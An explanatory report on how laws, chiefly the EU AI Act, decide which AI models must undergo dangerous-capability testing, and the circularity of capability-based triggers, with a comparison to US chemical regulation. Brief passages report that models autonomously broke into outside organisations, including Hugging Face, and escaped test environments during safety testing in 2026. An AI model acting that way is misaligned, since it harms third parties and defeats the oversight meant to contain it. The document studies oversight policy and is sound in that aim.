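# The circularity of capability-based triggers for AI testing duties

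## How the law decides which AI models must be tested

Some laws require the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to test it for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each law covers only some models, and its trigger is the fact about a model or company that brings the duty into force. Capability seems like a natural trigger because the concern is what models can do, but a developer may find out how capable a model is only by testing it. The duty to test can then depend on a test result that nobody has obtained yet, a problem referred to here as the circle.

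As of December 2026, the most important of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. Its rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) have applied since 2 August 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). In the United States, three states have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law is already in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal government has a voluntary scheme under an executive order of June 2026.

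### What a dangerous-capability evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some field. A dangerous-capability evaluation covers a field where skill could lead to severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

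The methods differ greatly in cost and in what they can prove. For misuse, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ones: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Many automated assessments are benchmarks, which let people compare models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. LAB-Bench, a common biology benchmark, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. A computer can mark the answers, so the test is easy to repeat and to run on many models. Multiple-choice questions don't capture the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse, where a person gets stuck, asks again and tries something else.

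In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares novices who work with AI to novices who work without it, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. In one such trial, a March 2026 collaboration between Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, some novices attempted biosecurity tasks with several leading models and others with only an ordinary internet search.

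The results of all these methods depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score badly on a weapons question because it declined to answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from an association of large AI developers, recommends keeping a version that refuses less often, for use only in testing. Even then, a low score proves less than a high one, because someone with better prompts might have gotten the model to complete the task. This is one reason to take seriously the warning in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

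According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with an older model's within days. If a model comes close to a level of concern, they test it for the particular skills that experts think a novice would need to cause serious harm. That takes a few days to a couple of weeks after they receive the model, and longer if the early findings look bad. Simulating a whole attack with human participants is "extremely resource intensive" and may not be feasible for every model. Testing also requires people with rare skills, such as virologists and security specialists, and engineers who know how to get the best performance from a model. Most large developers keep these testers in a separate team from the people who build the models.

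The cost of testing is harder to estimate. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. That figure is for keeping up with the frontier, not for testing one model. A realistic hacking test may need unpublished software flaws, and one of those can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model, down from weeks.

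### Why the duty covers only some models

Costs like these explain why lawmakers don't require a full evaluation of every model. Two weeks of testing is a modest expense for one of the largest AI companies, but it could cost a university group with a small model more than the rest of its project. If testers are already short of time for frontier models, a law that sent them thousands of harmless ones would make the important tests worse.

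Large developers sort their own models for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some set a minimum amount of training compute and assess a model below it only if it has a specialised ability that warrants a closer look. The Forum's example is a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Such a rule is a screen, which uses an easy first measurement to decide which models get a full evaluation.

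A legal trigger does this sorting with the force of law behind it, and there are four kinds to consider:

- A compute trigger depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act has a line at 10²⁵.
- A capability trigger depends on what the model can do.
- A reach trigger depends on how many people or businesses use the model.
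- A revenue trigger depends on the developer's income. California and New York both use $500 million a year, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

### The puzzle in one invented case

Suppose a laboratory of fifteen people spends about $300,000 training a small model on virology papers and genetic sequences. The model is unremarkable at most things. It may be very good at telling a beginner why an experiment with a virus went wrong, but nobody knows, because nobody has tested it carefully on such tasks. The law where the laboratory works requires developers to evaluate any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

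The laboratory's lawyer correctly advises that no known fact triggers the duty to test. A proper evaluation might cost more than the model did. If the laboratory pays for one and the result is alarming, it acquires a legal duty, has to build safeguards and probably has to delay the release. If the result is reassuring, the laboratory gains only peace of mind for its money. If it never tests, it can release the model immediately. The regulator may suspect that the model exceeds the capability threshold, but it has to show this before it can order the test, and it needs the test result to do so.

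The numbers are made up, but the situation is plausible. Cottier estimated that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, work that costs $900 today would cost between $1 and $100 a year from now. These estimates cover the price of using a model, not of making one, but they suggest that abilities that first appear in expensive models soon appear in cheaper ones.

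The laboratory's position depends on two features of this law. The regulator carries the burden of proof, and the measurement that triggers the duty is the same one the duty requires. If the trigger were instead a short benchmark that every developer had to run, the laboratory would find out in an afternoon whether the duty applied to it. If the laboratory had to show that its model was harmless, it would no longer benefit from not knowing what the model could do.

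Replacing the capability trigger with a compute threshold would remove the circularity, because the laboratory knows how much compute it used. But a $300,000 model is far below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the laboratory would still have no duty to test it, even if the model were dangerous. Any alternative to a capability trigger runs this risk to some degree, because a quantity that is easy to know in advance may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

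The American federal scheme can use a capability trigger without circularity because developers volunteer for the first measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under Executive Order 14409, security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and a model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, so a developer that doesn't want its model measured can decline to take part.

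### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A trigger based on a quantity needs a cutoff, which writers on AI policy usually call a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines thresholds as predefined values above which additional safety measures are necessary. It distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds, and gives each a different role.

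In their scheme, a compute threshold is an initial filter. Training compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, but a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early, which makes it useful for picking out models for further scrutiny and for some precautions, such as better security. They do not want it used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

That decision rests mainly on capability thresholds, which have been described as the key trigger for additional safety measures, including fast responses such as pausing development. Capability is more closely tied to risk than compute is, since any harm comes about through what the model can do. But it is still a proxy, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

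A risk threshold directly sets the acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Other industries use such thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds are in theory the ideal basis for decisions, but Koessler and her co-authors think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for that. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

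In this scheme, a filter selects the model, evaluators test it, and the result is then compared with a capability threshold to decide what safeguards the model needs. This process is not circular, but it becomes circular when a legislator uses the capability threshold earlier, to decide which models evaluators must test. The word "trigger" can obscure this difference, because for Koessler and colleagues a capability threshold triggers safety measures, whereas the triggers discussed here bring a testing duty into force.

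### Four questions to ask of any trigger

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' responses to 98 statements about thresholds. The survey ran in the autumn of 2024, and 166 of the 379 experts invited took part. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and governments should be able to enforce it. They were divided on training compute. Some praised it as easy to measure and verify, while others objected that developers can game it and that it can quickly become ineffective. These views are compatible, since a quantity can be both easy to check and easy to dodge. It therefore helps to consider the properties of a good trigger separately, as four questions.

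**When can the quantity be known?** A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but can't count its users until its release. Harm can now happen before release. Axios reported that OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during safety testing in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with the wrong goals will do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, a trigger that depends on anything after release comes too late for some of the worst cases.

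A trigger is verifiable if someone other than the developer can establish whether a model is over the threshold, using records or measurements that the developer does not control alone. Accountants already audit revenue, but checking a capability score requires access to the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Much of that access is also granted as a favour, and the former evaluator Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side".

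A trigger is game-resistant if a developer can stay below it only by giving up something it wants. Developers have good reasons to stay below, because testing costs money and delays a launch, and fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the only way to stay below is to sell a weaker model or turn away customers, most developers will probably accept the duty. If rearranging something on paper or running a half-hearted test is enough, they may well do that instead. Many of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues expected companies to underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay under risk thresholds.

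A trigger based on a quantity that tracks capability poorly can force tests on harmless models and miss dangerous ones, like the virology model in the invented case. How often these errors happen can change after the law passes, because developers react to the threshold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. So a trigger that is easy to game is unlikely to keep tracking capability, even if it did so well when the legislature chose it.

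## The circle in the EU AI Act, step by step

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. These are roughly the most capable models in existence, whose misuse or failure could do harm across the whole EU. A provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) has to test such a model for serious risks. The provider also has to work out whether its model is one. On a quick reading of the law, it can't do the second job until it has done the first. The argument goes like this:

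1. A provider must evaluate a model for serious risks only if it is a systemic-risk model.
2. A model is a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities.
3. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until somebody evaluates it.
4. The duty to evaluate therefore reaches only models that somebody has already evaluated.

If the argument worked, a company could avoid the duty to test by not testing. Whether it works depends on the exact wording of about a dozen provisions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but did not change the rules on classifying and evaluating these models.

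### What every provider owes, and what only some owe

The testing duty is in Article 55, which requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The article, which EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, also requires the provider to protect the model from cyberattack and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

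Premise 1 holds for at least tests of serious risks, although Article 53 seems to contradict it. The article requires providers of every general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that covers the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, and the AI Office can ask to see it. But it doesn't fix how many evaluations a provider runs or what they cover. Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation. For an ordinary model, it lists items such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the compute and the energy consumption. Only providers of systemic-risk models must also give the detailed account of evaluation methods, results and adversarial tests set out in a separate part of the annex. The provider of an ordinary model could therefore run a few general-knowledge benchmarks, test nothing related to viruses or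 hacking, and probably still file honest and complete documents.

Even thin documents are useful, because they are among the few things the AI Office can demand about a model that nobody has classified. But Article 53(2) exempts many open-source models. A provider doesn't have to write the documentation if it releases the model under a free licence and publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so the duty to record the evidence depends on a classification that the evidence might have supported. This matters less than it might, because anyone, including the AI Office, can download an open model and test it. For a closed model, the Office can get the documents, but it has to ask the provider for any access beyond what an ordinary customer has.

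### Does a model have to be tested to be in the class?

The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the systemic-risk class, and premise 2 omits the second. Under point (a), a model enters if it has high-impact capabilities, "evaluated" with suitable technical methods such as benchmarks. Under point (b), it enters if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The four-step argument includes only point (a), and it holds only if there is no other way in.

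Whether the definition in point (a) is itself circular depends on how one reads the word "evaluated". If evaluation is part of the condition, a model that nobody has evaluated is outside the class, whatever it can do, and the definition is circular. But the word may only describe how people should settle the question if it comes up. On that reading, a model belongs to the class as soon as it has the abilities, just as a driver can be over the alcohol limit before anyone tests them.

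The breathalyser interpretation fits the rest of the Act better. EU laws open with recitals, which are non-binding explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles. Recital 113 (DATUREX, *Recital 113*) covers a model that meets the requirements for the class although this had previously "not been known". That wording would be odd if a model could meet the requirements only after a test. So the conclusion of the four-step argument is probably false as a point of law, and the duty can bind a provider that has never tested anything.

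In practice this helps less than one would hope, because a provider may owe the duty without being able to tell, and the regulator can't tell either. Testing reduces this uncertainty but may not eliminate it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after it is on the market and others have started to use it. A provider could therefore run sensible tests and wrongly conclude, in good faith, that its model is ordinary.

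The gap also gives less conscientious providers a reason not to test. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. But it is hard to call a provider negligent for skipping a test that, given what it knew, the law didn't require. The case for negligence would be stronger if the provider had ignored clear signs, such as customer reports of surprising abilities or unanswered staff requests for a biology evaluation. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers only since August 2026, and what counts as negligence in such cases is an open question.

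These problems need separate remedies. Better drafting could fix a circular definition. A gap in knowledge requires some earlier sign of what the model can do, and the incentive not to look requires a rule that penalizes ignorance.

### The 10²⁵ line

Article 51(2) supplies the earlier sign. If a model's training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. This is a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law treats something as true until the affected party shows otherwise. Recital 111 describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability at the time the Act came into force, which is a fairly modest claim. The authors of the Act didn't need compute to be a precise measure of danger. They needed a number that somebody could have before the test. (What goes into the number is a subject of its own, taken up under training compute.)

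The presumption weakens premise 3, because the testing duties can apply to a large enough model before anyone knows what it can do. Recital 112 explains that training a big model takes a lot of planning, including reserving hardware in advance, so a provider can tell before training ends that the model will exceed the threshold.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* then requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". For a compute-heavy model, that may become known when managers approve the budget, months before there is a model to test. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a law firm's edition, sets the article beside recital 112, which is mainly about compute. The article applies the two-week limit to high-impact capabilities in general, however the provider learns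 of them. So a company that trains a small model and unexpectedly finds that it matches the leading models also has two weeks to notify the Commission. A company that never checks its model's capabilities would not know of anything to report.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by submitting arguments, along with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines narrow the arguments a provider can use. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider has to base its case on the model's capabilities.

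This reverses the incentive. A company that knows nothing about its model has no known duty below 10²⁵ FLOP, but above that line it has a duty it can escape only with evidence about what the model can do. To avoid the full evaluation, it will probably have to do some evaluation. So there is effectively no circle for models above the line, and the four-step argument applies to models below it.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council (the body of national governments) can block. They have three months to object, and either can ask for three more. A benchmark score with legal force would work for small models as the compute figure does for large ones, but everyone would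 have to run the benchmark. The consolidated Article 51 still contains only the original compute figure.

### Designation, and the seven criteria of Annex XIII

For a model below the threshold, that leaves point (b), under which the Commission can designate it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Either way, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. Some of these criteria can be known much earlier than others.

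| Criterion | Can anyone know it before testing the model? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Yes, the developer chooses it |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Size, yes. Quality is partly a matter of judgement |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Yes, by estimate |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | The types, yes. The thresholds depend on tests of other models |
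| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools | No, apart from the list of tools |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Yes, but only after release |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Yes, but only after release |

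Only (e) requires a test of the model itself. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the annex criteria, so a model doesn't have to meet all of them, and it can satisfy Article 51(1)(b) through its capabilities *or* its impact. The Commission could in principle designate a chatbot with an enormous number of business customers without running any evaluations. That is an exception to premise 2, since the model would enter the class because of who uses it.

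A small, unreleased model with one alarming skill has no users, and its parameters, data and compute all suggest that it is harmless. That leaves the Commission with (d), which may show that the model handles biological sequences, and (e), the one criterion that requires a test. So designation without a test is easiest to justify for big or popular models, which would probably attract attention anyway. For models below the compute threshold, the Commission would have to rely on (e). It might still try to designate such a model based on (d) and a few warning signs, but the provider could challenge that decision in court and would be more likely to win if the evidence was weak.

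A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait at least another six months before asking again.

### Can the AI Office test the model first?

The circle would matter much less if the regulator could evaluate a model to classify it. The Act comes close to allowing this, though the drafting is untidy.

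*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the documents it has collected aren't enough to tell. It may also investigate systemic risks, but only in "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This second ground is circular, because the Office would have to know the model's class before running the tests that could establish it.

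The compliance ground offers a way out of the circle. Providers must notify the Commission of models with high-impact capabilities, so to check whether a provider that has sent no notification is breaking that rule, the AI Office has to find out what its model can do. The Office can first demand documents and further information under Article 91 and, if the answers don't settle the matter, test the model under Article 92. Article 90 also allows an investigation to begin without a test result. The scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, and the Commission can then use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter".

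A determined lawyer could argue that, although Article 90 makes the powers in the chapter available, each power keeps its own conditions. Articles 52 and 92 also mention only alerts about a concrete risk, not those about classification. This looks more like careless cross-referencing than policy. The objection may not matter much, since the Commission can designate on its own initiative anyway, but it could still cause delay.

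If the AI Office gets as far as an evaluation, it has considerable powers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its parameters), the machines that host it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers are trying. When it hires outside experts, it has to look into their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

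None of this happens until somebody has a suspicion, most obviously from published benchmark scores or the Article 53 documents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two more sources, which rely on people: a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer could use the first to report a worrying internal result, but there is no such result if the provider never ran the test.

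The Digital Omnibus may help a little here. It lets the AI Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. These powers cover only some AI *systems* (finished products such as chatbots), mainly those where the same company or group makes both the product and the general-purpose model underneath. The Office may use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, so on a natural reading the Commission could use evidence from an inspection of the chatbot when it classifies the model.

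### The trouble with "most advanced"

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as has been "recorded" for the *most advanced* models of this kind. Even with perfect test results for its own model, a provider could still not know whether the model is in the class, because it also needs to know about other companies' models.

This creates a second circle, because classifying a model requires measurements of the leading models, and identifying the leading models requires having measured many models already. The compute threshold stops the regress. The leading companies train above 10²⁵ FLOP, so they have to test whether or not anyone has ranked them, and their results provide a basis for comparison. The word "recorded" also helps, because it seems to limit the comparison to capabilities that somebody has observed and written down, so a provider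 doesn't have to guess what a rival has in its laboratory.

The record is incomplete, though, and the leading companies write much of it themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules that depend on definitions it has little power over. Companies still partly decide for themselves what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that they made these decisions. If one company stops testing after a week and another after a month, their results are a poor basis for judging a third. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

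The definition is also vague about how many models count as the most advanced, and about whether a new model has to match them in every area. A model that is better than all of them at virology but worse at everything else might or might not qualify. Under Recital 111, the thresholds should be good predictors of a model's generality as well as its capabilities and risks, which suggests that breadth matters. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), quoted by the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu, focuses more on effects on public health, safety and security that can spread at scale, and one very dangerous skill could be enough to cause those.

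The European Commission's published questions and answers tie systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". A model can therefore drop out of that group without changing, because its rivals have improved. The 10²⁵ threshold, however, stays the same unless the Commission changes it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the code of practice for providers assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would be above the threshold within a few years. Most of those models wouldn't be among the most advanced by then. If their providers all tried to rebut the presumption, which they could, a procedure meant for exceptional cases would become routine, and each case would need evidence about both the model and the most advanced models at the time.

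### The gate in front of the gate

All of this applies only to general-purpose models, and whether a model is general-purpose also depends on its capabilities. The definition in Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* quotes, requires "significant generality". Taken literally, this would mean testing a model on many kinds of tasks to find out whether even the documentation duties apply to it.

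The European Commission dealt with this by using compute again. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A developer can check both conditions without running a benchmark. The Commission's Joint Research Centre did preparatory work with outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection external scientific reports inform implementation EU AI Act* (2025).

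The rule is indicative, so it has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech is over the compute figure but too narrow to be general-purpose. A model under the figure may still count if it is general. These borderline cases depend on capability again, so somebody has to look at what the model can do. But most developers will know whether their model counts.

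The definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion became an urgent issue after the incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke into outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its test environment. The law clearly has some bearing on models that are not yet on sale, because the guidelines count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training, and the duty to notify can begin even earlier. However, the exclusion is an argument against covering such a model.

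When a company uses a model only internally, the model's classification can affect whether it counts as placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider's own model doesn't count as placed on the market if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if it doesn't affect people's rights. This exception isn't available for systemic-risk models, so a company that keeps a powerful model to itself would have to know the model's class to know whether it can rely on the exception.

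### Two invented models

Suppose a company approves a plan to train a chatbot model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model will produce text and its training compute is far above 10²³ FLOP, so it is general-purpose. The compute is also above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The company knows this as soon as it approves the plan, and it then has two weeks to notify the Commission, although the model doesn't exist yet.

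Suppose the company thinks the model will be mediocre, perhaps because most of its training data is poor. It can argue this with its notification, but it needs evidence about capability, and in March it has only forecasts. If the Commission isn't convinced, the company has to carry out the full Article 55 evaluation, and its experts may spend weeks confirming that the model is as mediocre as the company predicted. This is a drawback of the presumption, but nobody needed a test result at any stage to find out whether the duty applied.

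The other model is the one from the fifteen-person virology laboratory. Suppose that it answers questions in text and that its training took 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of the systemic-risk line. It barely passes the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. The laboratory might reply that a model trained on virology papers does one narrow job, like the speech transcriber. If the Commission agrees, the narrowness that makes the model unusual takes it out of this part of the Act altogether. The laboratory then owes no Article 53 documentation, and the model cannot be the subject of an alert or a designation, because both are only for general-purpose models.

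If the Commission disagrees, the laboratory has to document the model, unless it releases the model as open source. The documents list the parameters, the data, the compute and any evaluations the laboratory ran, which may not include any on whether the model helps beginners with viruses. No presumption applies, but the model might still have high-impact capabilities under point (a). On the better reading of the Act, it would then have been in the class all along and the laboratory would have been in breach of its duties since release, but nobody would act on the breach because nobody would know about it.

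The testing duty has no effect unless someone from outside intervenes. Suppose a virologist on the scientific panel tries the model and is worried by what it can do. The panel sends an alert explaining its reasons. The AI Office asks the laboratory for information and gets an honest but unhelpful reply, so it demands access to the model and brings in experts to test it. The results are bad. The Commission designates the model, and the laboratory must then carry out the kind of evaluation that the regulator has just paid experts to do. The system has worked in a sense, but it depended on someone noticing, and by then the model had been available for months. If the laboratory had published the weights, copies would still be in circulation.

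### The record so far

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII, and its announcement of the start of enforcement in August 2026 names none. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document setting the year's priorities for secondary legislation under the Act, in which the Commission lowered the priority of some items, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. Article 52(6) does require the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

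Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's first choice, with the formal powers reserved for when dialogue isn't enough. That may work well with the large companies, most of which have signed the code of practice and are already in contact with the Commission. It is less clear how the Office would begin a dialogue with a laboratory it has never heard of.

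The Office is also short of staff. The unit in charge of these powers has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They can call on the 60-member scientific panel, which had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, thinks outside evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Digital Omnibus added a sentence to the Act promising the AI Office adequate resources, but the sentence gives no figure and is "without prejudice to the budgetary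 procedure".

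## The same circle in chemical and data protection law

Chemical regulators faced the same circularity long before anyone wrote a law about AI models. A company can make and sell a solvent for years without knowing whether it causes cancer, and the studies needed to find out are slow and expensive. The United States and the European Union adopted nearly opposite rules on who has to run them. EU data protection law has a milder version of the problem, in which an organisation has to judge how risky a project is before it has studied the risks.

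### The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976

About 62,000 industrial chemicals were already on the American market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1979, and the Act didn't require companies to test any of them. Section 4 allowed the EPA to demand tests only after it had found that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were insufficient to predict its effects, and that testing was necessary to provide the missing data. So the agency needed some reason to suspect a chemical before it could demand a toxicity test, and it often had none for a chemical that nobody had tested. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called this a "Catch-22".

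The wording was less circular than the nickname suggests, because "may present" requires less than proof of harm. The EPA could also skip the finding about risk if a company made the chemical in substantial quantities and either many people were exposed to it or a lot of it was likely to enter the environment. The EPA could establish those facts without a toxicity test.

The EPA still required very few tests. *Toxic Substances* (1990), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had complete test data for six chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that the EPA had ever required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%.

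Much of the trouble lay in the procedure. To require a test, the EPA had to issue a formal rule, with a published proposal and a round of public comment. In *Chemical Regulation*, testimony to the Senate on behalf of the GAO, Stephenson (2006) reported that a rule took between 2 and 10 years and could cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars. The rule then had to survive in court under a stricter standard of evidence than the usual one for federal agencies. A company that didn't want to test could wait. If a test did find evidence of harm, the EPA still had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. It had done so for only five chemicals or groups of chemicals in thirty years.

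The Act also gave companies little reason to look for problems. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started making a new chemical and include any test data it had, but it didn't have to produce any, and according to the GAO, most companies didn't. The EPA instead used computer models to compare each new molecule with similar ones that had already been tested, which it could do without having to fight for new tests. The models made mistakes, though the EPA believed, from limited checks, that false alarms were more common than misses. Stephenson reported that these reviews led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals, far more than the EPA ever managed to have tested under section 4.

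In 1998 the EPA invited companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they produced or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. By 2006 the industry had not agreed to provide data for more than 200 of them, and the EPA thought that some chemicals produced or imported in smaller amounts might need testing too. The GAO recommended that Congress let the agency require tests once production reached a substantial volume, without first having to make a finding about risk.

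### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote much of the Act in 2016, keeping the old way of requiring tests and adding another, now in section 2603 of the U.S. Code. The EPA can require new information whenever it needs it to evaluate a chemical's risks or review a notice about a new chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It can also order companies directly to provide the information instead of making a rule. In most cases it has to start with cheap screening tests and use the results to decide whether more tests are necessary. One recent order, for a chemical used in making plastics and textiles, starts with physical properties such as how well the chemical dissolves in water, and some of the later health studies depend on the earlier results.

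This removed most of the circle from the text of the law, and the new power can produce useful evidence. The first order covered the pigment Violet 29, and according to Chemical Processing's *TSA Chemical Review*, the data led the EPA to change how it assessed the pigment's health effects. But in April 2026, nearly ten years after the reform, EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contained only 15 chemicals. That is a lower yearly rate than the old count of almost 200 implies, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the EPA has used many of the new orders to fill particular gaps in evaluations already under way. Even so, 15 is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use.

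One explanation is that the EPA still has to justify every test. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* calls writing an order "complex and resource-intensive", and GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals since 2016.

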